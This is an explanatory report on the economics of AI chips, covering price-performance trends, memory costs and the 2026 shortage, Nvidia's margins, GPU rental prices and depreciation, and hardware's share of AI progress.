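People often cite a much faster rate under the name "Huang's law". In 2018 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the company's annual conference that its GPUs had sped up certain molecular simulations 25-fold in five years, while Moore's law would have given a tenfold speedup. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* traces the name to this speech. In 2024 Nvidia presented a version in which AI performance rose 1,000-fold in the eight years from the P100 to the B200, or 138% a year.

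Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this compares 16-bit operations on the old chip with 4-bit operations on the new one. It also assumes that the new chip can skip zeros. Without the factor of 4 from using fewer bits and the factor of 2 from skipping zeros, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year. Huang's law also describes speed per chip, not speed per dollar, and the launch price of Nvidia's best GPUs has risen by 23% a year since 2007. If prices rose at that rate over these eight years, speed per dollar grew by about 50% a year, close to the top of the other estimates.

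### Memory and the speed chips achieve

Processors can only work on data that has reached them, and memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic speed. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the peak 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can be read, rose 17-fold. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that bandwidth per dollar rose by only about 8% a year. Ma and Patterson also find that the cost of high-bandwidth memory rose by 35% from 2023 to 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, because taller stacks of denser memory are harder to make and package.

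The P100 can do about 26 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, and the H100 can do about 300. The H100's ratio suits training, which uses each number it reads many times, but not writing an answer for a single user. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the simplest case, the chip has to read all of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for every token. Each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip does one operation per byte. The H100's arithmetic circuits would then be idle more than 99% of the time.

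For a case like this, *MLSYSIM* (2026), a tool that models AI hardware, predicts that 10% more memory bandwidth would make each token arrive 8.8% sooner, while 10% faster arithmetic would make no difference. Companies avoid much of the waste by serving many users at once, because the chip can then read a weight once and use it for all of them. But it still has to read a separate record of each user's conversation, which gets longer with every token.

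Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than processor speed. *FengHuang* (2025) calculates that the ratio of peak speed to memory capacity rose about 34-fold from the V100 to the GB200, even though many newer models need more memory for each operation. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses only about 5% of its weights for any one token but has to keep all of them available.

Shorter numbers also help here, because four 4-bit numbers fit in the same space as one 16-bit number. From the P100 to the GB300, bandwidth per dollar roughly doubled when measured in bytes. Measured in numbers moved, it rose eightfold, or 26% a year, with the switch from 16-bit to 4-bit. The amount of memory-dependent work a dollar buys has therefore grown by between 8% and 26% a year, well below the 41% for 16-bit arithmetic.

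These limits are one reason why chips rarely reach their peak speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) puts the usual range in training at 20% to 70% of peak. Tensor cores add to the gap because they can't do every operation in a network. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) found that their gains in practice were smaller than the specifications suggested. None of the price-performance series corrects for the gap between peak and actual speed. If a developer got 50% of peak from the P100 but only 35% from the GB300, the 22-fold gain in 16-bit operations per dollar would be 15-fold, and growth would be 35% a year instead of 41%.

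### Which gains can happen again?

The switch from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers took three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. A 2-bit number has only four possible values, so each further halving loses much more precision than the last, and it also saves less. Lemieux and Overton note that multiplication in short formats now takes fewer resources than addition.

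Tensor cores have also provided most of the gains they can. Overhead uses 16% as much energy as the useful work, so eliminating it would save less than 14% of the energy for a matrix instruction. Nvidia can remove 64-bit circuits only once. Chips could skip more zeros than they do now if developers can make models that contain more zeros and work just as well.

Designers can keep adding dies for as long as packaging and cooling allow, but the buyer pays for each one. Shrinking transistors was once the most dependable source of repeated gains, but transistors no longer get cheaper as they shrink. Moving less data may have more potential. By Lemieux and Overton's 7 nm figures, reading a 16-bit number from high-bandwidth memory takes about 400 times as much energy as multiplying it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that future gains will come more from reducing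 this traffic than from adding arithmetic.

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they measured will continue, because much of the improvement came from short-term measures such as cutting precision. Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, is more optimistic. In 2024 he predicted another tenfold improvement in hardware efficiency from skipping more zeros, better number formats and moving less data, but he gave no date. If buyers received the whole improvement as lower prices, computation per dollar could grow 41% a year for just under seven years.

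## Do savings in manufacturing reach those who buy computing?

Only some of the savings reach buyers, because manufacturing accounts for a small part of what they pay. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make and reportedly sells for $30,000 to $40,000. Through 2025, buyers gained mostly from new generations of chips that offered more performance per dollar. Existing chips got cheaper slowly, with the price of an H100 falling 13% in two years. In 2026 the price of memory rose several-fold, and buyers risked paying more instead of saving.

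### Inside the price of a B200

Epoch AI breaks the production cost down roughly like this:

| Part of a B200 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% |
| Processor dies | $900 | 14% |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly, testing | $500 | 8% |

The last line is what remains of the $6,400 after subtracting the others. Packaging is the hardest part to estimate, because TSMC doesn't disclose what it charges Nvidia for CoWoS, its process for joining dies and memory. Epoch AI therefore estimates how much of TSMC's revenue comes from CoWoS, assigns a share to Nvidia, and divides that share by the 4.5 million to 5 million Blackwell chips it expects Nvidia to ship.

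The cost of failed packages is also uncertain, with a range of $420 to $1,700 per chip. The central figure implies that about 79% of packages work. If 90% did, each good chip would cost nearly $600 less, about as much as Nvidia would save if the processor dies cost half as much.

Memory's share was growing even before the shortage of 2026. Across the AI chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design, Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of spending on components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Processor dies stayed at 13% or 14%. Total spending on components grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. (The B200's 45% looks low beside these figures partly because the table lists failed packages separately. Counting the memory lost in them as a memory cost gives about 57%.)

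Nvidia's margin on a B200 priced at $32,000 is about $25,600, which has to cover research, software and sales staff before the company makes any profit. Nvidia says it spent $10 billion or more designing its modern GPUs. That comes to roughly $2,000 for each Blackwell chip, less than a tenth of the margin. Software and networking research would add to that, but it's hard to explain a margin this large by development costs alone. Nvidia can charge so much mainly because customers want more chips than it can supply and have few good alternatives.

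Nvidia's overall margin is somewhat lower, because it sells most Blackwell chips inside servers and racks along with less profitable parts. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, its gross margin was 74.8% on revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). That is about $29 billion of costs and $87 billion of gross profit. Some of the money goes back to customers, since Nvidia helps finance companies that couldn't otherwise afford its equipment.

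### Why Google and Amazon design their own chips

A company that buys enough chips can avoid Nvidia's margin by designing its own. Whether this pays depends on a simple ratio:

> chips needed to break even = cost of designing and supporting the chip ÷ saving per chip

Suppose a competitive chip and its software cost $5 billion to develop, and each unit saves $15,000 compared with buying from Nvidia. The project breaks even after about 333,000 units. Google and Amazon can use that many in their own data centres, where most of their chips go, according to Epoch AI. A smaller cloud company that needs 20,000 chips would save only $300 million, so it buys from Nvidia.

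Companies that design their own chips still pay the profit margins of TSMC, the memory makers, and often a firm that helps with the design. One such design firm, Alchip in Taiwan, expects a single new project for an American customer to bring in about $1 billion in 2027, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026).

Custom chips also need the same scarce parts as Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, but about 12% of its output of 3 nm to 5 nm processor dies. A buyer who switches from Nvidia to Google's TPUs may pay a smaller profit margin, but does not ease the memory shortage.

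Google and Amazon get the saving first, and other buyers get only what they choose to pass on. Google began recording revenue from selling TPU systems in the quarter to June 2026, and the investment bank Evercore ISI expects Google's TPU sales to outside customers to reach $75 billion in 2027, as EconoTimes reported. The TPU v6e would beat Nvidia's GB300 on price-performance if Google sold it at any gross margin below 60%, so Google could undercut Nvidia and still earn a large margin.

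This competition hasn't cut Nvidia's margin much so far. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure have their own AI chips, yet both already run racks of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Lior Prosor, a venture investor, told Observer that Nvidia may lose some of the inference market.

### What a dearer part does to the price

How much of a cost increase reaches the buyer depends on how Nvidia sets its prices. If it keeps the same percentage margin:

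> price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

At a gross margin of 80%, every extra dollar of production cost adds $5 to the price. If Nvidia instead keeps the same margin in dollars, an extra dollar of cost adds only a dollar. Starting from a price of $32,000, the two rules give very different results:

| Change | Added production cost | Price rise, same dollar margin | Price rise, same 80% margin |
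|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers cost 10% more | $90 | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Wafers cost 25% more | $220 | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| HBM costs $4 per gigabit | $3,260 | 10% | 51% |

The memory row uses the price that Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm, expects for HBM4, the newest type. At that price, the B200's 192 gigabytes (1,536 gigabits) would cost about $6,140, compared with $2,880 at Epoch AI's earlier price. The B200 actually uses the older HBM3E, so this only illustrates the size of the effect. Allowing for failed packages would raise all these figures by about a quarter.

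Nvidia could also keep its price at $32,000. With HBM at $4 per gigabit, its margin on a B200 would then fall from 80% to about 70%, still far above what most manufacturers earn. The company expects its overall gross margin to fall to 71% or 72% in the quarter after October, as it ships more Rubin chips. That suggests it is absorbing some of the higher cost of memory, but Rubin differs from Blackwell in too many ways to tell how much of the fall comes from memory.

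If wafers became 10% cheaper, a B200 would cost $90 less to make. Nvidia would have little reason to pass this saving on to buyers while it can sell every chip at the current price.

### How AI demand made memory expensive

The dies stacked in HBM are a type of DRAM, and manufacturers make them on the same production lines as the DRAM for servers, laptops and phones. As AI companies ordered more HBM, less capacity therefore remained for other DRAM.

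AI companies then began to compete for ordinary memory too. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running other software, need many conventional servers as well as GPUs. Counterpoint's Brady Wang says agents have created "unprecedented demand for conventional DRAM", according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*.

The contract price of one 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, a common kind of DRAM, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, or from $0.54 to $3.00 per gigabit. Epoch AI's price for HBM3E works out to about $1.88 per gigabit. If that price stayed the same, HBM went from costing over three times as much as DDR5 to costing less. HBM is also harder to make, so a manufacturer would have earned more from ordinary memory at those prices. This is probably why the price of HBM4 is heading towards $4 per gigabit.

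Many buyers paid less than the DDR5 price suggests. Counterpoint's average for all DRAM was lower, at $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026, because it also covers other types of memory. Even so, global DRAM revenue was just under $200 billion that quarter, 369% more than a year earlier. Nearly all of the increase came from higher prices, since the amount of memory shipped rose by only about 4%.

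Supply barely responded because a new memory factory takes years to build and existing ones were already busy. With so little extra memory to sell, prices rose until some buyers went without. Shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20%. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI server buyers face surprise price hikes after signing contracts* reports that KB Securities, a Korean broker, expects demand for DRAM to grow 25% in 2027 and supply only 18%. The broker thinks memory makers will meet only about 70% of their major customers' demand.

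Packaging had also been a bottleneck, but its supply grew much faster. According to the figures Epoch AI uses, TSMC could process about 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Over roughly the same period, packaging's share of spending on AI chip components fell from 19% to 15%.

In *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), TrendForce, another market-research firm, estimates that memory, including the flash chips used for storage, will make up 47% of the major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It also expects their total capital spending to grow 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. For every $100 they spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026 and $297 in 2027. Memory would take $93 of that in 2026 and $202 in 2027, leaving $105 and then $95 for everything else.

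If TrendForce is right, cloud companies will spend 50% more in total in 2027 but about 9% less on everything except memory. That seems unlikely to last, because memory is of little use without processors and buildings. The companies will either have to raise their budgets further or refuse to pay so much for memory.

### Repriced servers and dearer wafers

Server makers passed on the cost of memory even to customers who had already agreed a price. Korea JoongAng Daily, citing the Financial Times, reports that Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo and Supermicro have asked for more money at delivery, months after signing contracts, with some increases reaching 45%. It also describes a lawsuit in which the trading firm XTX Markets says it agreed to pay Dell about $549 million for servers, and that Dell later asked for another $62 million to $70 million because component prices had risen.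 Dell contests the claims.

Early in 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, server makers raised the price of AI servers by much more than their component costs had risen, to protect their margins against further increases. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters. This kept chips out of the rental market and pushed up rental prices, so people who rent computing also paid indirectly for the memory shortage.

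Wafers are getting more expensive too. Shilov (2026) reports in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* that TSMC plans to raise its base prices for advanced nodes by 5% to 10% in 2027. Customers who want more capacity for high-performance chips than they first requested would pay another 10% to 15%. In November, TechSpot reported that foundries had notified their Taiwanese chip design customers of increases of 10% to more than 20%. TrendForce forecasts increases of 5% to 20% across the foundry industry.

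These increases matter much less to AI buyers than the price of memory. Even a 25% rise would add only about $220 to a B200. The increases affect designers of cheap chips more, and some told their customers they might drop products.

TSMC's payment terms may affect AI companies more than its prices do. TSMC reportedly now considers customers' finances and the progress of their data centres when it allocates capacity. Each customer has a credit limit, and TSMC wants cash for any part of an order above it. A start-up with a good design but little money could have trouble getting wafers, whatever price it offered.

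### What it costs to rent a chip

Published rental prices often disagree because they cover different kinds of deal. SemiAnalysis explains that hourly and other short rentals are mostly leftover capacity. Most of the money is in longer contracts, which buyers and sellers negotiate privately. AI labs dominate the four- and five-year deals, which often cover 24,000 chips or more and let the seller borrow against the promised payments.

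Providers usually keep their on-demand prices fixed for long periods, even as the share of chips in use rises and falls. In a shortage, customers may therefore find nothing to rent long before the advertised price changes.

The price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, while a broader index slipped from $2.84 an hour to $2.80. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes how this index combines contract prices with prices from public sources and gives large cloud companies extra weight. Public prices often lag contract prices. On-demand H100s had also sold out by February, so a steady price did little to help buyers looking for chips.

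Advertised prices can also be higher than what people pay. In mid-October 2026, the median advertised rate for an H100 was $3.53, while an index of completed rentals was $2.74. EconoTimes cautions against comparing the two directly. The first came from only 36 listings, and the second gives more weight to larger rentals, which probably get discounts.

Rental price estimates for newer chips are even further apart. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $10.85 an hour for a B300, the upgraded Blackwell chip, on 28 November. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* cites an index price of $7.19 for the same chip in the second half of the month. The index comes from Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing capacity.

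| Measure | Chip | Date in 2026 | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts | H100 | April | $2.10 to $2.70 |
| Completed rentals | H100 | mid-October | $2.74 |
| Advertised on-demand rates | H100 | mid-October | $3.53 |
| Implied price | H100 | 28 November | $2.95 |
| Implied price | H200 | 28 November | $6.88 |
| Implied price | B200 | 28 November | $9.52 |
| Implied price | B300 | 28 November | $10.85 |
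| Liquid Compute index | B300 | late November | $7.19 |

Rents for newer chips rose a lot in 2026, though their exact level is uncertain. According to calculations by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported by Asianet Newsable, rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, and in late November it cost 2.3 times as much to rent. The index behind that figure had jumped 15% in a week, so the exact ratio is doubtful, but it is consistent with a memory shortage.

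At $9.52 an hour, a B200's rent would equal its $32,000 purchase price after about 140 days of continuous use. Owners also spend a lot on the rest of the cluster and on running it, and most earn less under longer contracts. Still, an owner with chips free to rent has gained far more from the shortage than the extra cost of memory would explain.

Most renters didn't pay these prices immediately. If contracts last three years and expire evenly, one in 36 comes up for renewal each month. Six months after rents jump by 40%, a sixth of renters have moved to the new rate, so the average rent has risen by about 7%. Any fall in rents would reach renters equally slowly.

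Prices have also moved differently for people who buy an AI system's output than for those who rent chips. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that the price of tokens had fallen nearly 60% since May, according to Observer. Token prices can fall while rents rise if each chip produces more tokens an hour, or if users switch to cheaper models.

### The fall in November

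Rents for the newest chips had begun to fall by the end of November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which relays the report, an executive at one inference company said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's best chips had dropped 30% to 40% in a few weeks.

Other evidence points to a smaller fall. Eugene Cheah, who runs the inference company Featherless AI, said he had signed leases of three to five years for B200s and B300s at up to 20% below the October average. On-demand B200 rents fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November in data from Ornn, which tracks computing prices. Rents may then have recovered a little, since the implied B200 price in the table had risen 4.7% in a week.

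SpaceX, which rents out computing capacity, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12 amid a wider fall in rental prices, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社 (*英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌*, 2026). The agency also reported that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, confirmed the cut but said prices for the large clusters used to train models were still rising.

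New US export controls led Asian data centres that had expected to rent chips to Chinese companies to offer them to Americans instead, and Liquid Compute's B300 index fell 7%, though it was still 58% higher than a year earlier. The redirected chips are a one-off addition to supply, and the market may absorb them quickly.

The other reason, which could last longer, is that AI companies want fewer chips for now because borrowing has become more expensive and data centres are hard to finish on time. NOWnews reports that at a trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, thinks the fall has only begun if the reports are true. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the world still has far too little computing infrastructure. A few weeks of data can't show who is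 right, and both men may have money at stake.

On 1 December, S&P Global Energy launched daily assessments of US rental prices for four Nvidia chips to make prices easier to compare. The assessments cover only publicly available services, so they won't show what AI labs pay under private contracts.

### How fast do chips lose value?

Anyone who buys a chip to rent out has to guess how long it will earn money. If an H100 lost about 28% of its value each year, the rate Cottier and colleagues used, it would be worth 37% of its original price after three years. Cloud companies that write chips off evenly over six years would still value it at 50%, while a four-year schedule would give 25%.

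Past rents allow a rough test of a six-year schedule. The midpoint of the range for a one-year H100 contract was $3.05 an hour in the first half of 2023, according to SemiAnalysis, and $1.70 in October 2025. The later rent was 56% of the earlier one after about two and a half years, close to the 58% that the schedule predicts.

This slightly overstates how much value the chip kept, because some of the rent pays for electricity, spare parts and other running costs. After subtracting 39 cents an hour for these, as in the earlier cost estimates, the income left for the hardware is 49% of the original. A straight-line decline at that rate would reach zero after about five years. But GPUs were scarce in 2023, so the starting rent was probably unusually high and the underlying loss of value somewhat slower.

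In 2026 old chips became more valuable. By March, some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier, according to SemiAnalysis. By November, some were paying up to twice the original rate for H100-generation chips, according to Kress. Andreessen Horowitz found that rents for every GPU it tracked were 9% to 143% higher than a six-year depreciation schedule would predict.

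*The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (Ornn Data, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the shortage. It argues that older GPUs will be used as long as people want open-weight models, because anyone can download these models and run them on rented chips, including old ones. The cheapest suitable open-weight model completed a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. Running one on rented chips cost between $0.12 and $0.35 per million output tokens, if the chips were in constant use.

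Ornn sells data on GPU prices, Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and Nvidia sells the chips, so all three would benefit if buyers believed that chips last. Their evidence also comes from a year of severe shortage. It shows that the analysts who expected H100 rents to collapse when Blackwell arrived were wrong, but it is a weak basis for predicting what a B200 will earn in 2031.

A chip can also stay in use long after it has become a bad investment. An H100 that rents for $2.95 an hour and costs 39 cents an hour to run would still cover its running costs if its rent fell by 85%. Its owner might never recover the purchase price, but would keep it switched on unless a newer chip could make better use of the same space and electricity.

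### A memory cycle or a lasting shortage?

Memory has been through booms and busts before. When prices are high, manufacturers build factories, and prices collapse when the new capacity arrives a few years later. Counterpoint puts server memory at about $1 per gigabit at the previous peak, in 2018, and DRAM later sold for 20 to 30 cents. That suggests a fall of 70% to 80%, though the two figures may not cover the same products.

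A few signs suggest that memory prices are peaking again. DRAM prices rose more slowly after the first half of 2026, and the benchmark price of flash memory stopped rising in October after 21 months of increases. TechRadar reports that the chairman of Transcend, which makes memory products, expects prices to level off but thinks they are unlikely to fall.

TrendForce disagrees. It expects DRAM contract prices to rise another 10% to 15% in the last quarter of 2026, and to rise faster in early 2027. Memory makers expect supply to stay tight into 2028 and beyond. ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto wafers, doesn't expect to meet demand through 2028 either, according to TechSpot. Hardly anyone in the industry forecasts lower prices, though sellers have little reason to predict the end of a shortage.

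The two views can be reconciled. Manufacturers can't add much supply in 2027, so prices should stay high as long as AI companies keep ordering. If those companies cut back, prices could fall quickly, because memory factories cost so much to build that their owners usually keep them running even when prices are low. Unsold servers and falling rents in November make such a fall more plausible than it seemed in the spring. A shortage until about 2028, followed by a fall in prices, looks more likely than permanently expensive memory, but the timing is very uncertain.

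High prices also pay for the capacity that could end the shortage. Samsung's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was a record of about $80 billion, more than twice Bajarin's estimate of the cost of a large factory for TSMC's newest nodes, though memory factories have different costs and Samsung has other uses for the money. TSMC cites investment in new capacity as one reason for its 2027 price increases. Bajarin thinks the industry would have moved to new nodes much more slowly without AI.

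Buyers in 2026 are therefore paying for factories that will mostly serve later customers. If demand weakens just as those factories open, memory prices and computing rents could both fall to low levels, and companies that bought chips at 2026 prices would bear much of the loss.

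## How much of AI progress has come from cheaper hardware?

Cheaper hardware explains about a fifth of the growth in training compute, the number of operations developers use to train their largest models. Most of the rest came from higher spending. Better algorithms have also let developers get more out of each operation, and when those gains are included, hardware's direct share of AI progress falls to about an eighth. These shares only divide up the growth arithmetically, so they can greatly understate how much a particular advance depended on cheap chips, as they do for the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition.

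### Why training runs grew

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles data on 500 clusters of AI chips capable of large-scale training and fits trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up between 2019 and early 2025. The speed of these systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and their hardware cost, adjusted for inflation, by a factor of 1.9, so a dollar of hardware bought about 1.3 times as much speed each year as the year before. Measured in logarithms, this improvement accounts for 30% of the growth in speed, and extra spending accounts for the other 70%.

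The same growth also splits into yearly increases of 1.6 times in the number of chips and 1.6 times in speed per chip. The increase in speed per chip overstates what buyers gained, because faster chips cost more. For the totals to match, the hardware cost per chip must have risen by about 19% a year.

The cost data are rough. Pilz and colleagues think 90% of their figures are within a factor of three of the true cost. The results also depend heavily on which systems are compared. Summit, the US government machine that led in 2019, cost about $200 million, while Colossus, the machine from Elon Musk's xAI that led in March 2025, cost about $7 billion. Colossus was over 50 times as fast but cost 35 times as much, so speed per dollar rose only about 1.5-fold in six years. Summit was probably unusually cheap because governments often get larger discounts on hardware, so the trend across all 57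 systems is better evidence.

A faster cluster is only one reason why training runs got bigger. Developers also ran their clusters for longer and got them slightly closer to peak speed. For models since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that training time grew 1.53 times a year and utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved, about 1.1 times, though only 22 models had data on utilisation. Combining these with the figures from Pilz and colleagues gives:

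| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on hardware | 1.9× | 45% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53× | 30% |
| Speed per dollar | 1.32× | 19% |
| Utilisation | 1.1× | 7% |
| All four multiplied | 4.2× | |

Epoch AI's direct estimate of growth in training compute is also a factor of 4.2 a year, but the close match is partly luck. Pilz and colleagues use 1.4 for the growth in training time, which would lower the product to 3.9. Their cluster trend also includes government machines, and company-owned clusters alone grew faster, by a factor of 2.7 a year. If speed per dollar grew by 25% to 50% a year, roughly the range in the price-performance studies, it would account for 16% to 28% of the growth in training compute.

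Longer runs also cost more, since a run that takes 50% longer uses the cluster for 50% longer. For the developer, about three-quarters of the growth came from spending more on each run, and a quarter from getting more computation per dollar.

### Why the published rates don't multiply

Cottier and colleagues found that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016. If computation grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, a dollar bought 1.75 times as much computation each year as the year before. The table's figures for speed per dollar and utilisation together imply only about 1.45 times as much.

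Google's TPUs explain much of the difference. Cottier and colleagues had no sale prices for TPUs, so they estimated what the chips cost to produce. When models trained on TPUs are excluded, the cost of a training run rose about 3 times a year, and the amount of computation a dollar bought rose about 1.4 times a year. Even with those models included, the 90% interval for cost growth is 2.0 to 2.9 times a year, so the two sets of figures don't clearly conflict.

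Missing data cause a similar problem within a single study. Epoch AI estimates that chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and training time by 1.53. These multiply to about 3.6, noticeably less than the 4.2 estimated for total training compute. Developers disclose different details about different models, so each trend covers a slightly different set of models. When Epoch AI used only the models with all three figures, the product grew by a factor of 4.3 a year.

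Pilz and colleagues give two reasons why their 1.9 is lower than Cottier's 2.4. The first, that training runs got longer, is right, because longer runs cost more but don't raise the price of the cluster. The second, the growing cost of research staff, can't be a reason, because the 2.4 covers only hardware and energy.

### What is changing

Training runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely. A developer who wants a model by a certain date can start early with today's chips and methods, or start later with better ones. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L achieves:

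> result by the deadline ∝ L × e^(−g × L), which is largest when L = 1 ÷ g

Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year and hardware price-performance by a factor of 1.35. Together these give a continuous growth rate of about 1.4 per year and a best training run length of about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate. If hardware stopped improving, the best length would be about 11 months, so hardware progress shortens it by about 2 months. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, growth in training compute would have to come mostly from larger clusters and better chips.

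Spending has also sped up at the leading companies. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on computation is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If a dollar bought 1.3 times as much computing speed each year as the year before, cheaper hardware would account for 19% of the growth in OpenAI's computation and 16% of the growth in Anthropic's.

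Electricity gives a rough check. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power roughly quadrupled each year, according to Epoch AI. More electricity therefore accounts for about 79% of the growth in computing power, and more computation per watt for about 21%.

In 2026, price changes may have contributed nothing to AI progress, or slowed it, at companies that rented chips at the new rates. Those companies got more computation only by spending more.

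### Computation and algorithms

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. A method that needs a tenth as many operations is ten times as efficient. Ho and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Over about the same period, the computation used in training runs grew ten-million-fold. Measured in logarithms, computation accounts for 62% of the combined progress and algorithms for 38%. If cheaper hardware contributed 19% of the growth in computation, it contributed about 12% of the combined progress.

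The estimated algorithmic gain of 22,000 has been criticized because newer models tend to use both better algorithms and more computation, which makes the two effects hard to separate in historical data. Whitfill (2025) argues that correcting for this may make the gain about ten times smaller.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain experimentally. They took a small transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most individual improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains over an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced, gives a factor of 21.7, but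 the measured gain from combining them was only 7.9. Including published estimates for untested improvements still left the total under 100.

They argue that this is because the largest gains depend on scale. They trained LSTMs with up to about 20 million parameters and transformers with up to about 29 million, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy accuracy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If this trend held up to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the transformer's advantage would be 352-fold.

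The other gain that grew with scale came from correcting how developers sized their models. Following influential advice from 2020, they put most extra computation into larger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that the amount of training data should grow just as fast as model size. The old advice did little harm in small runs, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that correcting it made training 3.7 times as efficient at the same 2023 budget. The remaining improvements contributed a factor of 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,400, or 2.1 times a year, and the two that depend on scale account for 88% of the total when measured in logarithms.

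The division of progress between computation and algorithms is partly arbitrary. The transformer was an algorithmic advance, but most of its advantage appeared only because developers kept paying for larger training runs. Crediting all the scale-dependent gains to more computation raises hardware's share of progress from about 12% to about 18%. This is a high estimate, because larger runs would have gained much less without the transformer.

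For small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved efficiency only about 20-fold over the whole period, while a decade of Moore's law would give a 32-fold improvement. A hobbyist or small laboratory therefore probably gained at least as much from cheaper chips as from better algorithms.

The measured pace of algorithmic progress also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. For a series of ever larger models that use mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but the advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. A forecaster who projects the 63% forward would be predicting gains that require no new inventions and don't help developers who already use transformers.

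These results extrapolate a very long way, from networks with at most 29 million parameters to 2023 training runs of about 10²² FLOP. LSTMs might also have done better at scale with more tuning, which few people have tried. The study didn't test training data, and it stops in 2023, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to these models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, though at a much higher cost per answer.

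### Cheaper experiments

Cheaper computation can also improve algorithms indirectly, because researchers have to test their ideas on chips. This uses most of a developer's research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies:

| Company | Spending on computation for research and development | Share for final training runs |
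|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of operations is probably higher because experiments usually use chips less efficiently. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies with far smaller budgets than OpenAI, still spent most of their money on things other than final runs, even though they could in principle copy what had worked for the leaders and skip many of the experiments.

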